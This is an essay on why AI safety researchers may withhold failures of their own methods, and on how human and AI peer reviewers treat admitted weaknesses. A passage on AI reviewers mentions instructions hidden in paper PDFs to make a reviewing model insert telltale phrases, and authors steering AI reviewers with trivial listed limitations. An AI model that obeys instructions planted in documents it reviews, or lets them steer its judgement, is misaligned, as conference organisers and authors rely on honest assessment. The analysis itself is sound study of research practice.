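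Nobody knows the value of *d*. The closest relevant measurement comes from *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026), which used a language model to extract limitations from 2,700 NeurIPS papers from 2022 and 2023 and from the public discussion of each paper. The average paper stated six or seven limitations, and the discussion added another 10 to 12. Reviewers evidently find many limitations that authors don't mention. But most criticisms in a review concern things visible in the paper, such as a missing comparison, and a review can't include hidden failures that the reviewers missed. Estimating *d* would require access to the authors' unreported results.

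The model also leaves out what happens after acceptance. If other researchers later expose the failure, the authors may lose much of their credit for the paper. Suppose a paper whose failure reviewers missed has a 40% chance of being exposed this way, and that exposure halves its value to its authors. The expected value of hiding then falls from 0.29 to 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.01 = 0.234, and disclosure, at 25%, becomes the better choice. The risk of exposure should make authors more candid about methods that many people will want to attack, but it does little for obscure methods, which may never attract a critic.

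A team that suspects its filter will fail in long conversations can test it only in short ones and truthfully say so in the paper. Reviewers then see a routine scope limitation instead of a bad result. If such papers were accepted 32% of the time, skipping the test would serve authors better than either hiding the failure or reporting it. Skipping the test may also be worse for safety than concealment, because a team that hides a failure knows about it and can warn someone later, whereas without the test nobody knows whether the filter fails. Reviewers can ask for the experiment, but under the 2026 timetable NeurIPS authors had only five days to reply.

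Authors care about more than acceptance. Some would report a serious failure regardless of the consequences, and the model can't be used to estimate how many.

### Why reviewers may not treat silence as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that hiding information should backfire on sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers.

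Suppose every safety team knows what share of attacks its filter stops, and these shares are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If reviewers assumed that a filter with no published figure stopped the average 50%, every team with a higher figure would publish it. The teams that didn't publish would then average 25%, so those between 25% and 50% would want to publish too, which would lower the average again. This would continue until only the teams with the very worst filters had nothing to gain by publishing, and reviewers could safely assume that any unpublished figure was close to 0%.

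The argument depends on reviewers knowing when a team is withholding a result. In machine learning, they usually can't tell whether a team left out a test with damaging results or never ran the test.

Suppose that half of all new filters would fail against a determined attacker, that 30% of teams test for this, and that teams report the test only when the filter passes. Out of 100 papers, 15 report a success, 15 hide a failure, and 70 have no test to report. Of those 70 untested filters, 35 would fail. A reviewer reading one of the 85 papers that report no test should therefore estimate a 59% chance (50 in 85) that its filter would fail. That is only slightly higher than the 50% the reviewer would have assumed before reading the paper, whereas a reported failure would have raised the estimate to 100%.

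If 90% of teams ran the test, the same calculation would give 50 failures among 55 silent papers, or 91%. Readers would then have almost as much reason to doubt a silent paper as one that admits a failure. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate how conferences might get more disclosure by making attack tests routine than by urging authors to be candid. A compulsory Limitations section doesn't have this effect, because authors can fill it in without running any particular test.

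Reviewers must also be willing to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a paper doesn't discuss its limitations. NeurIPS partly discourages this by generally letting authors leave out that discussion. Finally, the argument assumes that disclosure has no drawbacks of its own, but some authors need permission to publish, and others worry about who will read the result.

### Company approval

Many researchers at AI companies need their employer's approval to submit a paper, and the employer may dislike a bad result for different reasons than a conference reviewer would.

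The closest reported case to withholding an own-method failure comes from Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). Researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research (ITdaily, *Gemini Above All*).

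All four accounts rely on the same newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence. The models were also commercial products, and a company has more to lose from a bad result about a product than from one about an experimental safeguard.

Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* reported that Meta had begun to require additional review before its FAIR research lab could publish. Some employees felt that this limited their scientific freedom, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. Extra review gives someone the opportunity to remove bad results, though it doesn't mean they will.

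The allegations about OpenAI concern the topic of research more than the reporting of a method's failures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. In late 2025 *WIRED* reported, citing four people, that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The company said it had only widened the scope of its economics team, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

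A similar dispute arose in 2026 over what external evaluators may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had both said in September that evaluators should be free to publish their findings, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could make public, to protect their trade secrets. Stan's (2026) summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that they wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new ones. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when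 it has made large cuts.

The stories rest mostly on former employees and unnamed sources, some of whom may have had grievances. Trade secrets are also a legitimate concern. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information a company considers secret can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, so a company could remove evidence of a failure while sincerely trying to protect its technology.

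The Limitations sections show no sign of companies removing bad results. Thaeprasit and colleagues found admissions of poor performance in 9.0% of papers whose authors all worked for large companies and in 6.9% of papers with no large-company authors. The difference could easily be due to chance. But the comparison can't include papers that a company blocked from publication, and its list of large companies covers only publicly traded ones, so it would have left out OpenAI and Anthropic.

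Company approval can change the decision model considerably. Suppose a company approves 95% of papers that don't mention a failure and 70% of those that do. With the earlier numbers, hiding the failure gives the authors a 0.95 × 0.29 = 27.6% chance of getting the paper accepted. For disclosure to match this, reviewers would have to accept 39% of the candid papers that reached them. That is more than the 35% they accept when they know of no failure, so reviewers would have to prefer papers that disclose a failure, not just forgive the failure.

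Company approval also makes the penalty for candour harder to measure. ICLR's records of rejected papers begin at submission, so they omit papers that an employer held back. A study of those records could find that reviewers treat candid papers fairly and still miss most of the pressure on the people who write them.

### Fear of helping attackers

Authors sometimes have a better reason to withhold a failure, because describing how a safeguard breaks may help people break it. The risk depends on who uses the safeguard. If a company relies on a filter to protect millions of conversations, an attacker can exploit a published flaw the same day. A flaw in a prototype that nobody has deployed is of little use to an attacker, unless deployed filters share it. Most new methods in conference papers are prototypes, so security should rarely be a good reason to conceal a method's failure in the paper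 that introduces it.

Authors can also choose how much detail to give. They might publish the failure rate, warn affected companies in advance and withhold the working attacks. This compromise is reasonable for a complicated attack but works less well for a simple one. An attacker who reads that a filter fails in long conversations already knows to prolong the conversation. Withholding the attacks also prevents reviewers from checking the reported failure.

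Secrecy doesn't remove the flaw, and attackers may find it on their own. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Adaptive evaluation applies the same idea to AI safeguards. By that standard, a filter that works only while nobody knows its weakness was never secure, and the companies using it need to know about the weakness. The argument for delaying publication is strongest when a fix is on its way, because a short wait protects users and does little harm to other researchers. But if no fix exists, waiting for one could mean never publishing.

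Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a result was withheld for security or commercial reasons. DeepMind reportedly blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems because, according to ITdaily, it didn't want to seem hostile. A reader who noticed only that no such papers were appearing could have assumed the company was protecting the public. One way to check is to ask whether the researchers privately warned the people who rely on the safeguard, because concern about attackers is a reason to leave a weakness out of a conference paper but not to hide it from those users.

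## How human reviewers respond to negative results and admitted weaknesses

Many authors believe that reviewers punish papers for admitting weaknesses. The best way to test this is to give randomly chosen reviewers versions of a paper that differ only in the result. Researchers have done this in psychology, medicine and economics, and the version with the unwelcome result did worse in each field. The evidence from machine learning comes from real reviews, where papers that report failures may also be weaker in other ways.

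### Experiments that changed only the result

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) reports an early experiment of this kind. Seventy-five reviewers for a journal that championed behaviourist psychology received an invented study of whether children lose interest in an activity after being rewarded for it. Behaviourists recommended such rewards and mostly denied that they did any harm.

Every reviewer saw the same introduction and methods. Two of the five groups saw the same two curves, but Mahoney swapped the labels between groups, so one group read that rewards helped and the other read that they backfired. A third group received no results and was told that the editor would assess them separately. The last two groups received ambiguous results, with a discussion that favored one conclusion or the other. Mahoney obtained 67 reviews and put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

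| Version of the paper | Rating of the methods | Recommendation | Reviewers who noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results support behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results contradict it | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

The manuscripts in Mahoney's study described identical methods, but reviewers thought much less of the methods when they disliked the result. These reviewers were also nearly three times as likely to mention a misprint Mahoney had overlooked, which gave a number of children that was impossible under the study's design.

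Reviewers who saw no results recommended the paper about as strongly as those who saw favourable results. So they did not treat missing results as a bad sign, though they had been told that the results would come later.

Each group had only about a dozen reviewers, and reviewers who read the same version often disagreed. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a survey of 52 experiments on peer review, Boudreau (2026) warns that a few unusually harsh or lenient reviewers in one group could have produced such differences by chance.

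Emerson and colleagues later ran a much larger experiment, using an ordinary null result rather than one that challenged a school of thought. In 2008 and 2009, two orthopaedic journals sent 238 reviewers an invented clinical trial, in which the treatment made a difference in one version and not in the other. Of the 210 reviewers who replied, 97.3% recommended publishing the positive version and 80.0% the null version. The researchers had planted errors in both versions, and reviewers found an average of 0.41 in the positive one and 0.85 in the null one. Reviewers again rated the methods lower in the null version (7.53 against 8.24), although the methods were identical.

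The planted errors were real, so reviewers were right to point them out in the null paper but unfairly lenient with the positive one. This bias is hard to forbid because a reviewer can obey the NeurIPS and ICML instruction not to punish candour and still read a disappointing paper more suspiciously, find more genuine mistakes in it and lower its score for them.

Two other experiments suggest that the size of the penalty varies a lot. For *Metascience on Peer Review* (2020), Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz added an invented abstract to the submissions for a 2015 psychology conference they were organising. The science blogger Neuroskeptic reports in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* that the 127 reviewers scored the version with statistically significant results about one point higher out of ten. The organisers thought this was too little to affect acceptance rates much.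 However, the abstracts were at most 300 words, so reviewers had little methodology to criticise, and the organisers were unusually interested in publication bias.

Economists penalized null results more heavily. *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, 2023) reports an experiment in which about 500 academic economists read short descriptions of hypothetical studies. When the main finding was a null result, they put the chance of publication 14.1 percentage points lower and rated the study lower in quality and importance. In a follow-up, PhD students and other junior researchers thought the null results were much less precise, even though the stated margin of error was the same. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as PhD students did, so experience doesn't seem to reduce the penalty.

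Chopra and colleagues also told some economists what experts had predicted. When experts had expected a large effect, the penalty for a null result grew by 6.3 points, though it should have shrunk if reviewers valued surprise. This suggests that contradicting a popular belief, as NeurIPS asks of its Negative Results papers, may make reviewers doubt the study. But the economists were mainly predicting what a journal would do, and they did not see a complete paper, which might have persuaded them.

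### What carries over to machine learning

Machine learning reviewers probably also look harder for faults in papers that report negative results. They too work anonymously and under time pressure, and they rarely rerun the experiments. A failed test gives them reason to wonder whether the settings were poor or the code had mistakes, so authors can expect harder questions about the rest of the paper too.

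The size of the penalty in the orthopaedic trial doesn't carry over to large machine learning conferences, because the trial's reviewers recommended acceptance nearly every time and these conferences accept about a quarter of submissions. For a paper with a 35% chance of acceptance, subtracting the trial's 17 percentage points would leave 18%, while multiplying the odds of acceptance by the same factor as in the trial would leave only 6%. The trial doesn't show which calculation is better, and neither accounts for author replies or the area chair's judgement.

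The penalty could be larger in machine learning because a new safety method has no users yet, whereas a null result about a medical treatment can be useful to doctors who might otherwise prescribe it. It could also be smaller, because the experiments changed a paper's main finding, while a safety team that reports one failed test usually has successful results as well. Mahoney's mixed results did worst, but they were ambiguous, unlike the results for a filter that clearly works in short conversations and clearly fails in long ones.

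Mahoney's findings also suggest that the response depends on the reviewer. A reviewer whose own research relies on probes may resist a paper in which a probe fails, while one who doubts probes may welcome it.

None of these experiments reproduces the choice authors face between reporting a failure and leaving it out. The orthopaedic trial compared a treatment that worked with one that didn't. To study the authors' choice, researchers would need three versions of a paper about a safety filter: one in which the filter passes a difficult test, one in which it fails, and one that doesn't mention the test. Comparing the ratings of the first two would show how much reviewers care about the filter's performance, and comparing the last two would show how much authors lose by reporting the failure.

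### Reading real reviews for signs of a penalty

ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers not to reject a paper merely because its results are negative. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, studied how reviewers break this and similar rules. They had GPT-4 search 684 reviews of 476 papers from 2022 for passages that might dismiss a paper for a poor reason. It found 1,776, and researchers with reviewing experience classified 500 of them.

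The most common poor reason reviewers gave was a demand for extra experiments without proper justification, followed by complaints about novelty and about the quality of the English. Objections to negative results were not among these three. Most of the passages were one sentence long.

Objections to negative results could be a tiny share of the poor reasons even if reviewers often object when they see a negative result. For example, this would be true if only ten of the 476 papers had reported one and a reviewer had objected to all ten. Calculating how often reviewers object would require knowing how many of the papers reported a negative result.

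Reviewers who dislike a result may also give other reasons for their criticism. In the experiments, they criticised the methods. A reviewer put off by a failed test might similarly ask for more experiments or call the work insufficiently novel, and Purkayastha and colleagues would have had to classify the passage by what it said. Even that was difficult, and their two annotators agreed only modestly when they used the official descriptions of the poor reasons. They agreed somewhat better once the team added fuller descriptions and examples.

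In Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues' (2023) *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*, poor reasons of this kind make up 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews, which doesn't mean that 24.3% of reviews were poor. The report doesn't break the figure down by type of reason, so the share that involved negative results is unknown. Authors also have an interest in calling a damaging review unfair. Neither these complaints nor the classified passages include how good the papers were, so they can't show whether reviewers penalised candour or weaker work.

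*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) used reviewing records from 28,358 ICLR submissions between 2017 and 2025 to look for what distinguishes accepted papers. Papers with code, data or other supplementary material were accepted 44.0% of the time, compared with 32.5% for papers without. Among papers with low or borderline scores, those with faster and longer author replies were also accepted more often.

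They looked at reviewer disagreement, author replies, submission strategy and presentation, but did not record whether a paper reported a negative result or discussed its limitations. Their results are also correlations. Authors who share their code may have done more careful work, so the 11-point difference doesn't show that uploading code would improve a given paper's chances.

Some of the patterns suggest how admitting a failure could hurt a paper's chances. Among papers with an average score between 5 and 6, the acceptance rate was 32.7% overall but 18.8% where the reviewers' comments were mostly negative. Among high-scoring papers, reviewers disagreed more about the rejected ones than the accepted ones. Jung and colleagues take this to mean that one strongly negative review can outweigh several good ones. If they are right, a reported failure could get a paper rejected even if three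 of its four reviewers admired the authors' honesty. But some papers deserve their negative comments, so the lower acceptance rate may partly reflect weaker papers.

Researchers could use ICLR's records for a better study. They could match each submission that reports a failure of its own method with one on the same topic that has a comparable headline result but reports no such failure. This would reduce the problem of unequal quality, but it couldn't show how the candid papers would have fared if they had omitted their failures, because only a paper's authors know what they left out.

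### How noisy decisions change the risk

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of its submissions to two separate sets of reviewers. *ACL'23 Peer Review Process* (Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, 2023), a guide for reviewers, reports that the results suggest the other set would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

At a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions, this means that each committee accepts 12.5% of all papers against the other's judgement, so the two disagree about 25% of submissions. They would disagree about 37.5% if both picked papers at random. Decisions are therefore much better than random, but a rejection is weak evidence about the quality of any one paper. Boudreau similarly concludes from experiments on peer review more widely that reviewers are better at filtering out unacceptable submissions than at ranking good ones.

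Randomness in reviewing affects which papers risk rejection by admitting a flaw. In a simple model, a paper is accepted when its quality plus a normally distributed random error exceeds a fixed threshold, and reviewers subtract half of that error's standard deviation when a paper reports a failure.

| Chance of acceptance without the failure | Chance after reporting it |
|---|---|
| 98% | 93% |
| 84% | 69% |
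| 50% | 31% |
| 16% | 7% |

If reviewers made no random errors, admitting a flaw would endanger only papers just above the bar. The second paper could report its failure and still get in. With noisy reviewers, reporting it lowers the paper's 84% chance of acceptance by 15 percentage points. Noise helps papers that are barely good enough, which would otherwise be certain to fall below the bar after admitting a flaw. But it gives researchers with strong papers a reason to keep quiet, which they wouldn't have under perfect reviewing.

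Noise in reviewing also makes it hard for authors to learn from experience whether candour hurts them. If reporting a failure lowered the chance of acceptance from 35% to 25%, a researcher would need about 330 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. An author who discloses a failure and gets rejected may blame the disclosure when the cause was an unlucky choice of reviewers, and then advise students not to disclose failures. Authors could therefore keep fearing candour even if reviewers had stopped penalising it.

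Authors can resubmit, which makes a noisy rejection less harmful. If each attempt were independent, a paper with a 35% chance of acceptance each time would need 2.9 submissions on average, and one with a 25% chance would need four. On these figures, candour would add about one submission. That may mean several months' delay, which matters more to a student about to finish a PhD than to a professor.

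### When the rejection is public

Reviewers tend to judge a resubmitted paper more harshly if they know it was previously rejected, an effect known as resubmission bias. ICLR leaves rejected papers and their reviews online, so later reviewers can look up what earlier ones said. If the paper was candid about a failed test, they may find a detailed discussion of that failure.

Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, surveyed 2,385 people who had taken part in machine learning reviewing, most of them as both authors and reviewers. They invited everyone involved in ICLR 2025. More than 80% supported publishing the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27.1% wanted conferences to release rejected papers. About 40% ranked resubmission bias as the most important of five possible effects of a fully open policy.

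A few respondents described revising a paper substantially and then receiving a word-for-word copy of an old review. Among authors, 28.4% said they sometimes avoid conferences that publish rejected submissions. Of the 411 who explained why, more than half mentioned bias against resubmitted papers. Others worried about their reputation or about unfair criticism staying online, and some held back papers they felt were unfinished.

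These are opinions and recollections, and the survey had no questions about papers that admit failures, so it can't show that such papers suffer more from resubmission bias than others do. The concern is still plausible, because authors who admit a failure supply a criticism that every later reviewer can reuse. If a public rejection lowered the chance of acceptance by five percentage points on each later attempt, the candid paper in the earlier example would need 1.6 extra submissions instead of 1.1.

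The survey also shows a weakness in using ICLR to study candour. ICLR's openness makes its rejected papers available for study, but it also keeps some authors away. If those with an awkward failure to report are especially likely to submit elsewhere, the candid papers at ICLR will come disproportionately from authors who were confident of a good reception. Comparing acceptance rates there could then make candour look safer than it is.

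### Would a worse paper have been accepted?

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, suggested that reviewers ask themselves whether they might have accepted a paper "if the authors had done a worse job". In their example, one paper presents a simple idea that improves performance and also reports two negative results. Another gets the same improvement by combining three ideas but never tests them separately. Reviewers should prefer the first paper. The second may look like more work, but readers can't tell which of its ideas matter.

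They based their proposal on their experience as authors and reviewers, not on an experiment. They thought reviewers often felt obliged to accept a paper with strong numbers despite its flaws, partly because there was no guarantee that anyone would fix or even notice those flaws at the next conference.

The test works well for a safety paper with one failed result, such as the earlier example of a filter that stops 90% of attacks in short conversations and 35% in long ones. A worse paper would have tested the filter only in short conversations. A reviewer who would have accepted that paper has no good reason to reject this one, because the filter is the same and readers know more about it. Mahoney's reviewers did nearly the opposite when they rated a paper with no results well above one with unwelcome results.

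A reviewer could object that accepting the less thorough paper would have been a mistake, and that consistency is no reason to repeat it. The objection has some merit if the authors claim that their filter protects all conversations, since their own test shows that it doesn't. They could narrow the claim to short conversations, and the reviewer could then judge whether a filter for those is worth publishing. If it isn't, the reviewer should have rejected the less thorough paper too, for claiming more than its authors had tested.

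Reviewers can satisfy Lipton and Steinhardt either by accepting a paper that reports a test its method fails or by rejecting one that leaves the test out. Accepting both would remove the penalty for candour, but it wouldn't reward authors for the weeks they spent on the extra test. To make the test worth running, reviewers would have to mark down a paper on a safety filter for omitting it. That is harder than reacting to a bad result, because they have to notice that the test is missing.

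It could also encourage reviewers to demand more experiments without saying why, the habit Purkayastha and colleagues found most often. A reviewer who wants the filter tested in long conversations can avoid this by explaining why the test matters.

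## How AI reviewers respond to admitted weaknesses

Language models now write or help write many of the reviews at machine learning conferences. A model may judge an admitted failure differently than a person would, and authors can't tell in advance which will review their paper.

### How much reviewing AI does

In 2026, ICML's *LLM Policy* had two rules for reviewers. The stricter rule banned them from using language models. The looser one let them use a model to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to ask about the paper's strengths and weaknesses. For 29.4% of main-track papers, authors insisted on the stricter rule.

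Many reviewers broke ICML's rules on using LLMs. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed 1,486 ICML reviewers and area chairs after the decisions. Of the reviewers barred from using LLMs, 22.5% admitted using one, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted at least one forbidden use. ICML had also hidden instructions in the PDFs telling any LLM that read them to put two telltale phrases in its review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the conference rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the rules. The hidden instructions exposed only about 1.5% of reviews written under the ban.

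Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classed 52.2% of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the looser rule. Detectors often mistake polished human writing for AI text, so these figures don't show how many reviewers let a model judge the paper.

In 2026, ICLR allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Pangram flagged 21% of that year's reviews as AI-generated, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026). ICLR (2025) responded to complaints about poor AI-generated reviews before the decisions were out. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, written for 2027, requires reviewers who use a model to also submit their original assessment in their own words.

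NeurIPS told its 2026 reviewers not to share submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs", but it ran an experiment with a sanctioned one. For each paper, it randomly assigned each participating reviewer to work alone, use the model freely, or use it with structured guidance. Area chairs then assessed the reviews without knowing which condition each came from. NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results yet.

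None of this is an official AI review, but AAAI, another large AI conference, ran a pilot that produced one for every main-track paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, 2026) describes the pilot.

ICML ran an experiment in which it moved 1,686 randomly chosen papers from the looser rule, which permitted some AI use, to the ban, and compared them with 15,191 that stayed. The moved papers had an acceptance rate of 27.0% and an average score of 3.31 out of 6, compared with 26.5% and 3.32 for those that stayed. Permitting some AI use therefore made almost no difference on average, but it could still have affected papers that report failures of their own method. If one paper in 20 did so and the looser rule lowered each of their scores by 0.3 points, the overall average would fall by only 0.015, which is too little for this experiment to detect.

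### Repeating the authors' own list

In a December 2024 study, Ye and colleagues compared the weaknesses raised in human and AI reviews of ICLR 2024 papers with the limitations the authors had stated themselves. According to the summary in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the models were 4.5 times as likely as people to repeat a limitation the authors had disclosed.

This measures overlap. If the authors write that they tested only two models and a review raises the same point, the two match, whether the reviewer copied the point or noticed it independently. Some of the difference may also arise because human reviewers see little use in telling authors about weaknesses they have already admitted, and ACL Rolling Review discourages its reviewers from doing so.

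Still, a reviewer that takes its criticism from the authors' own list of weaknesses puts honest authors at a disadvantage. If a team writes "our filter fails in long conversations," that admission can become the most damaging criticism in the review.

Authors can also exploit an AI reviewer that relies on the Limitations section. If they fill it with harmless admissions, such as testing only in English or using a small dataset, the reviewer will focus its criticism on those. Li, Xiong and colleagues note that ICLR treats hiding instructions in a paper to manipulate a model as research misconduct. A carefully chosen list of trivial flaws could have a similar effect without breaking any rule.

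Neither consequence necessarily changes the score, because a model can repeat every limitation and still recommend acceptance. Ye and colleagues also found that models gave high ratings to papers with little substance, so the models they tested were not simply harsh. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may rely less on the authors' list of limitations.

### Finding flaws that authors don't mention

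A team that admits its method's weaknesses is at less of a disadvantage if AI reviewers also catch the weaknesses that other teams conceal. Human reviewers aren't very good at this. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had inserted into a paper. GPT-4 could identify certain flaws.

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewing system that reads a paper three times before judging it. The team tested it by planting contradictions in 257 conference papers. With four reviews per paper, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions that concerned a main claim, about four times as many as the best existing system. It did less well on real mistakes in a set of withdrawn papers, mostly in mathematics and physics, where it raised a concern similar to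 the stated reason for withdrawal 26% of the time, compared with 5% to 18% for the other systems.

Better error detection should make authors more careful about inconsistencies, but it does little to expose a failed experiment they omitted. If a paper makes claims only about short conversations and reports tests only on short conversations, it contains no contradiction to find. An AI reviewer can request tests on longer conversations, but like a human reviewer, it can't tell whether the authors have already run them.

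### Lower scores for papers about failure

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied review scores by simulating a conference with 100 real ICLR submissions, spread over ten topics, and 100 papers written by a model. For each submission, one model played three reviewers, the authors replying to them, and the area chair. The latest version of the study uses GPT-5.5 and repeats the main comparisons with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro. In a check on 100 submissions, half of which ICLR had accepted, the three models' scores predicted ICLR's decision between 66% and 80% of the time.

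Low-scoring papers went through up to five rounds of revision based on the AI reviews. Most of the human-written papers that still scored badly at the end were about limitations or risks, including analyses of how models fail, audits for bias, and studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Real ICLR reviewers had given these papers average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and several were accepted.

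Li, Gu and colleagues then paired each paper about limitations with a paper proposing a method that human reviewers had given the same score. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro each scored the papers about limitations 0.475 points lower on a ten-point scale, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 points lower. The gap is larger than the one between AI-written and human-written papers, where the same models scored the AI-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher.

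The researchers suspect that training models to give positive responses causes the gap, but they didn't test this. The comparison also can't show whether the human reviewers or the models are right, since the humans might be too generous to papers that expose failures. The simulation included only 100 human papers, so the matched groups must be small.

The result is still worrying for safety research, because red-teaming and adversarial robustness make up about a quarter of the field's accepted papers. Li, Xiong and colleagues provide weak support from a larger sample. They had 12 models review 898 NeurIPS and ICLR papers, and most gave higher ratings than people did. On ICLR 2025 papers, this gap was smaller or less consistent for AI safety and fairness than for areas such as machine learning systems.

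Both results concern a paper's subject, and jailbreak studies usually attack somebody else's model. A paper that presents a working filter and reports where it fails is about a method, so it would fall into the favoured group in Li, Gu and colleagues' comparison. Neither result shows whether admitting the failures would lower its score.

If AI reviewers tended to score generously, that wouldn't help the team much, since its paper competes with others for acceptance. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from the three conferences. Reviews written with AI help were more lenient towards weaker papers, and the ratings in fully AI-generated reviews fell within a narrow range. When scores are close together, losing a few tenths of a point can drop a paper below many competitors.

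### What AI reviewers look for

AI reviewers also criticise different things from human reviewers. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, compared GPT-5-mini's reviews of 1,441 papers with the human ones. People wrote more about novelty and clear presentation, while the model focused on empirical rigour and technical implementation. Li, Xiong and colleagues later found that nearly all 12 models they compared devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than people did, and several devoted a larger share to reproducibility. Teo and colleagues likewise found that their system put more weight on validity and less on novelty.

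A reviewer who cares less about novelty has one fewer reason to mark down a paper that reports its own method's failure, since such failures rarely surprise anyone. A reviewer who cares about rigour may give the paper credit for a demanding test, but could also treat the failed test as proof that the method is unsound. The comparisons record which topics reviewers raise and don't separate these two reactions.

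Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths, and found that its ratings depended heavily on how they worded the request. If a reviewer asks a model for reasons to reject a paper, the model will probably list the failure the authors admitted.

### A penalty for cautious wording

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, came closer to testing candour itself. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them accepted, in a confident style and a hedged one. They instructed it to keep the results and the scope of the claims the same. For example, a problem that "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version "appears challenging" in the hedged one.

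All six AI reviewers preferred the confident versions. The effect was strongest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5 out of 10, it would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident form and 2.8% only in their hedged form. GPT-5.5 gave both versions the same score 72% of the time, but it also favoured the confident version when the scores differed.

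Further tests on three of the models suggested that the hedges were the main cause. Adding hedges to a confidently worded paper lowered its score with all three. Removing emphatic words such as "clearly" had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant for only one model.

The hedged papers were unusually cautious, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals, so a normal amount of hedging should lower review scores much less. They also scored lowest of all versions on an automatic check of factual consistency, so the rewriting may have weakened the claims themselves.

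Reporting a failure is different from hedging, though careful authors tend to do both. "The filter stops 35% of attacks in conversations of more than 50 turns" reports a weakness without hedging. "Our approach may perhaps be somewhat less effective in longer interactions" has several hedges and gives almost no information. If AI reviewers penalise the second style, authors can avoid that part of the penalty by stating the failure plainly with its number, but they might still lose points for the poor result.

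### What a direct test would vary

A direct test would give AI reviewers two versions of the same paper that differ only in whether they admit a weakness, but nobody appears to have published such a test. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* instead proposes testing whether examples of failed research make AI reviewers better at spotting errors.

Researchers could test how AI reviewers respond to admitted weaknesses with the method that *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026) used to study statements about AI use. The study took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, replaced only the section in which authors state how they used AI, and had six AI reviewers rate the different versions. None gave a significantly lower rating when the statement admitted to AI help with writing, coding or research. Three did when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments,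 and all six did when it said that AI had done everything. These results don't show how the same reviewers would treat a failed experiment.

As with human reviewers, the main comparison would be between a paper that reports a failed test and the same paper without that report. To avoid inventing results, researchers could take papers that already report a failure of their own method and replace that passage with a neutral one of the same length. A third version could say, as a limitation, that the authors had not run the test. This would show how much of any penalty authors could avoid by admitting only to a missing test. Researchers could also check whether reviews that repeat the admitted failure give lower scores, which Ye and colleagues' measure of overlap does not show.

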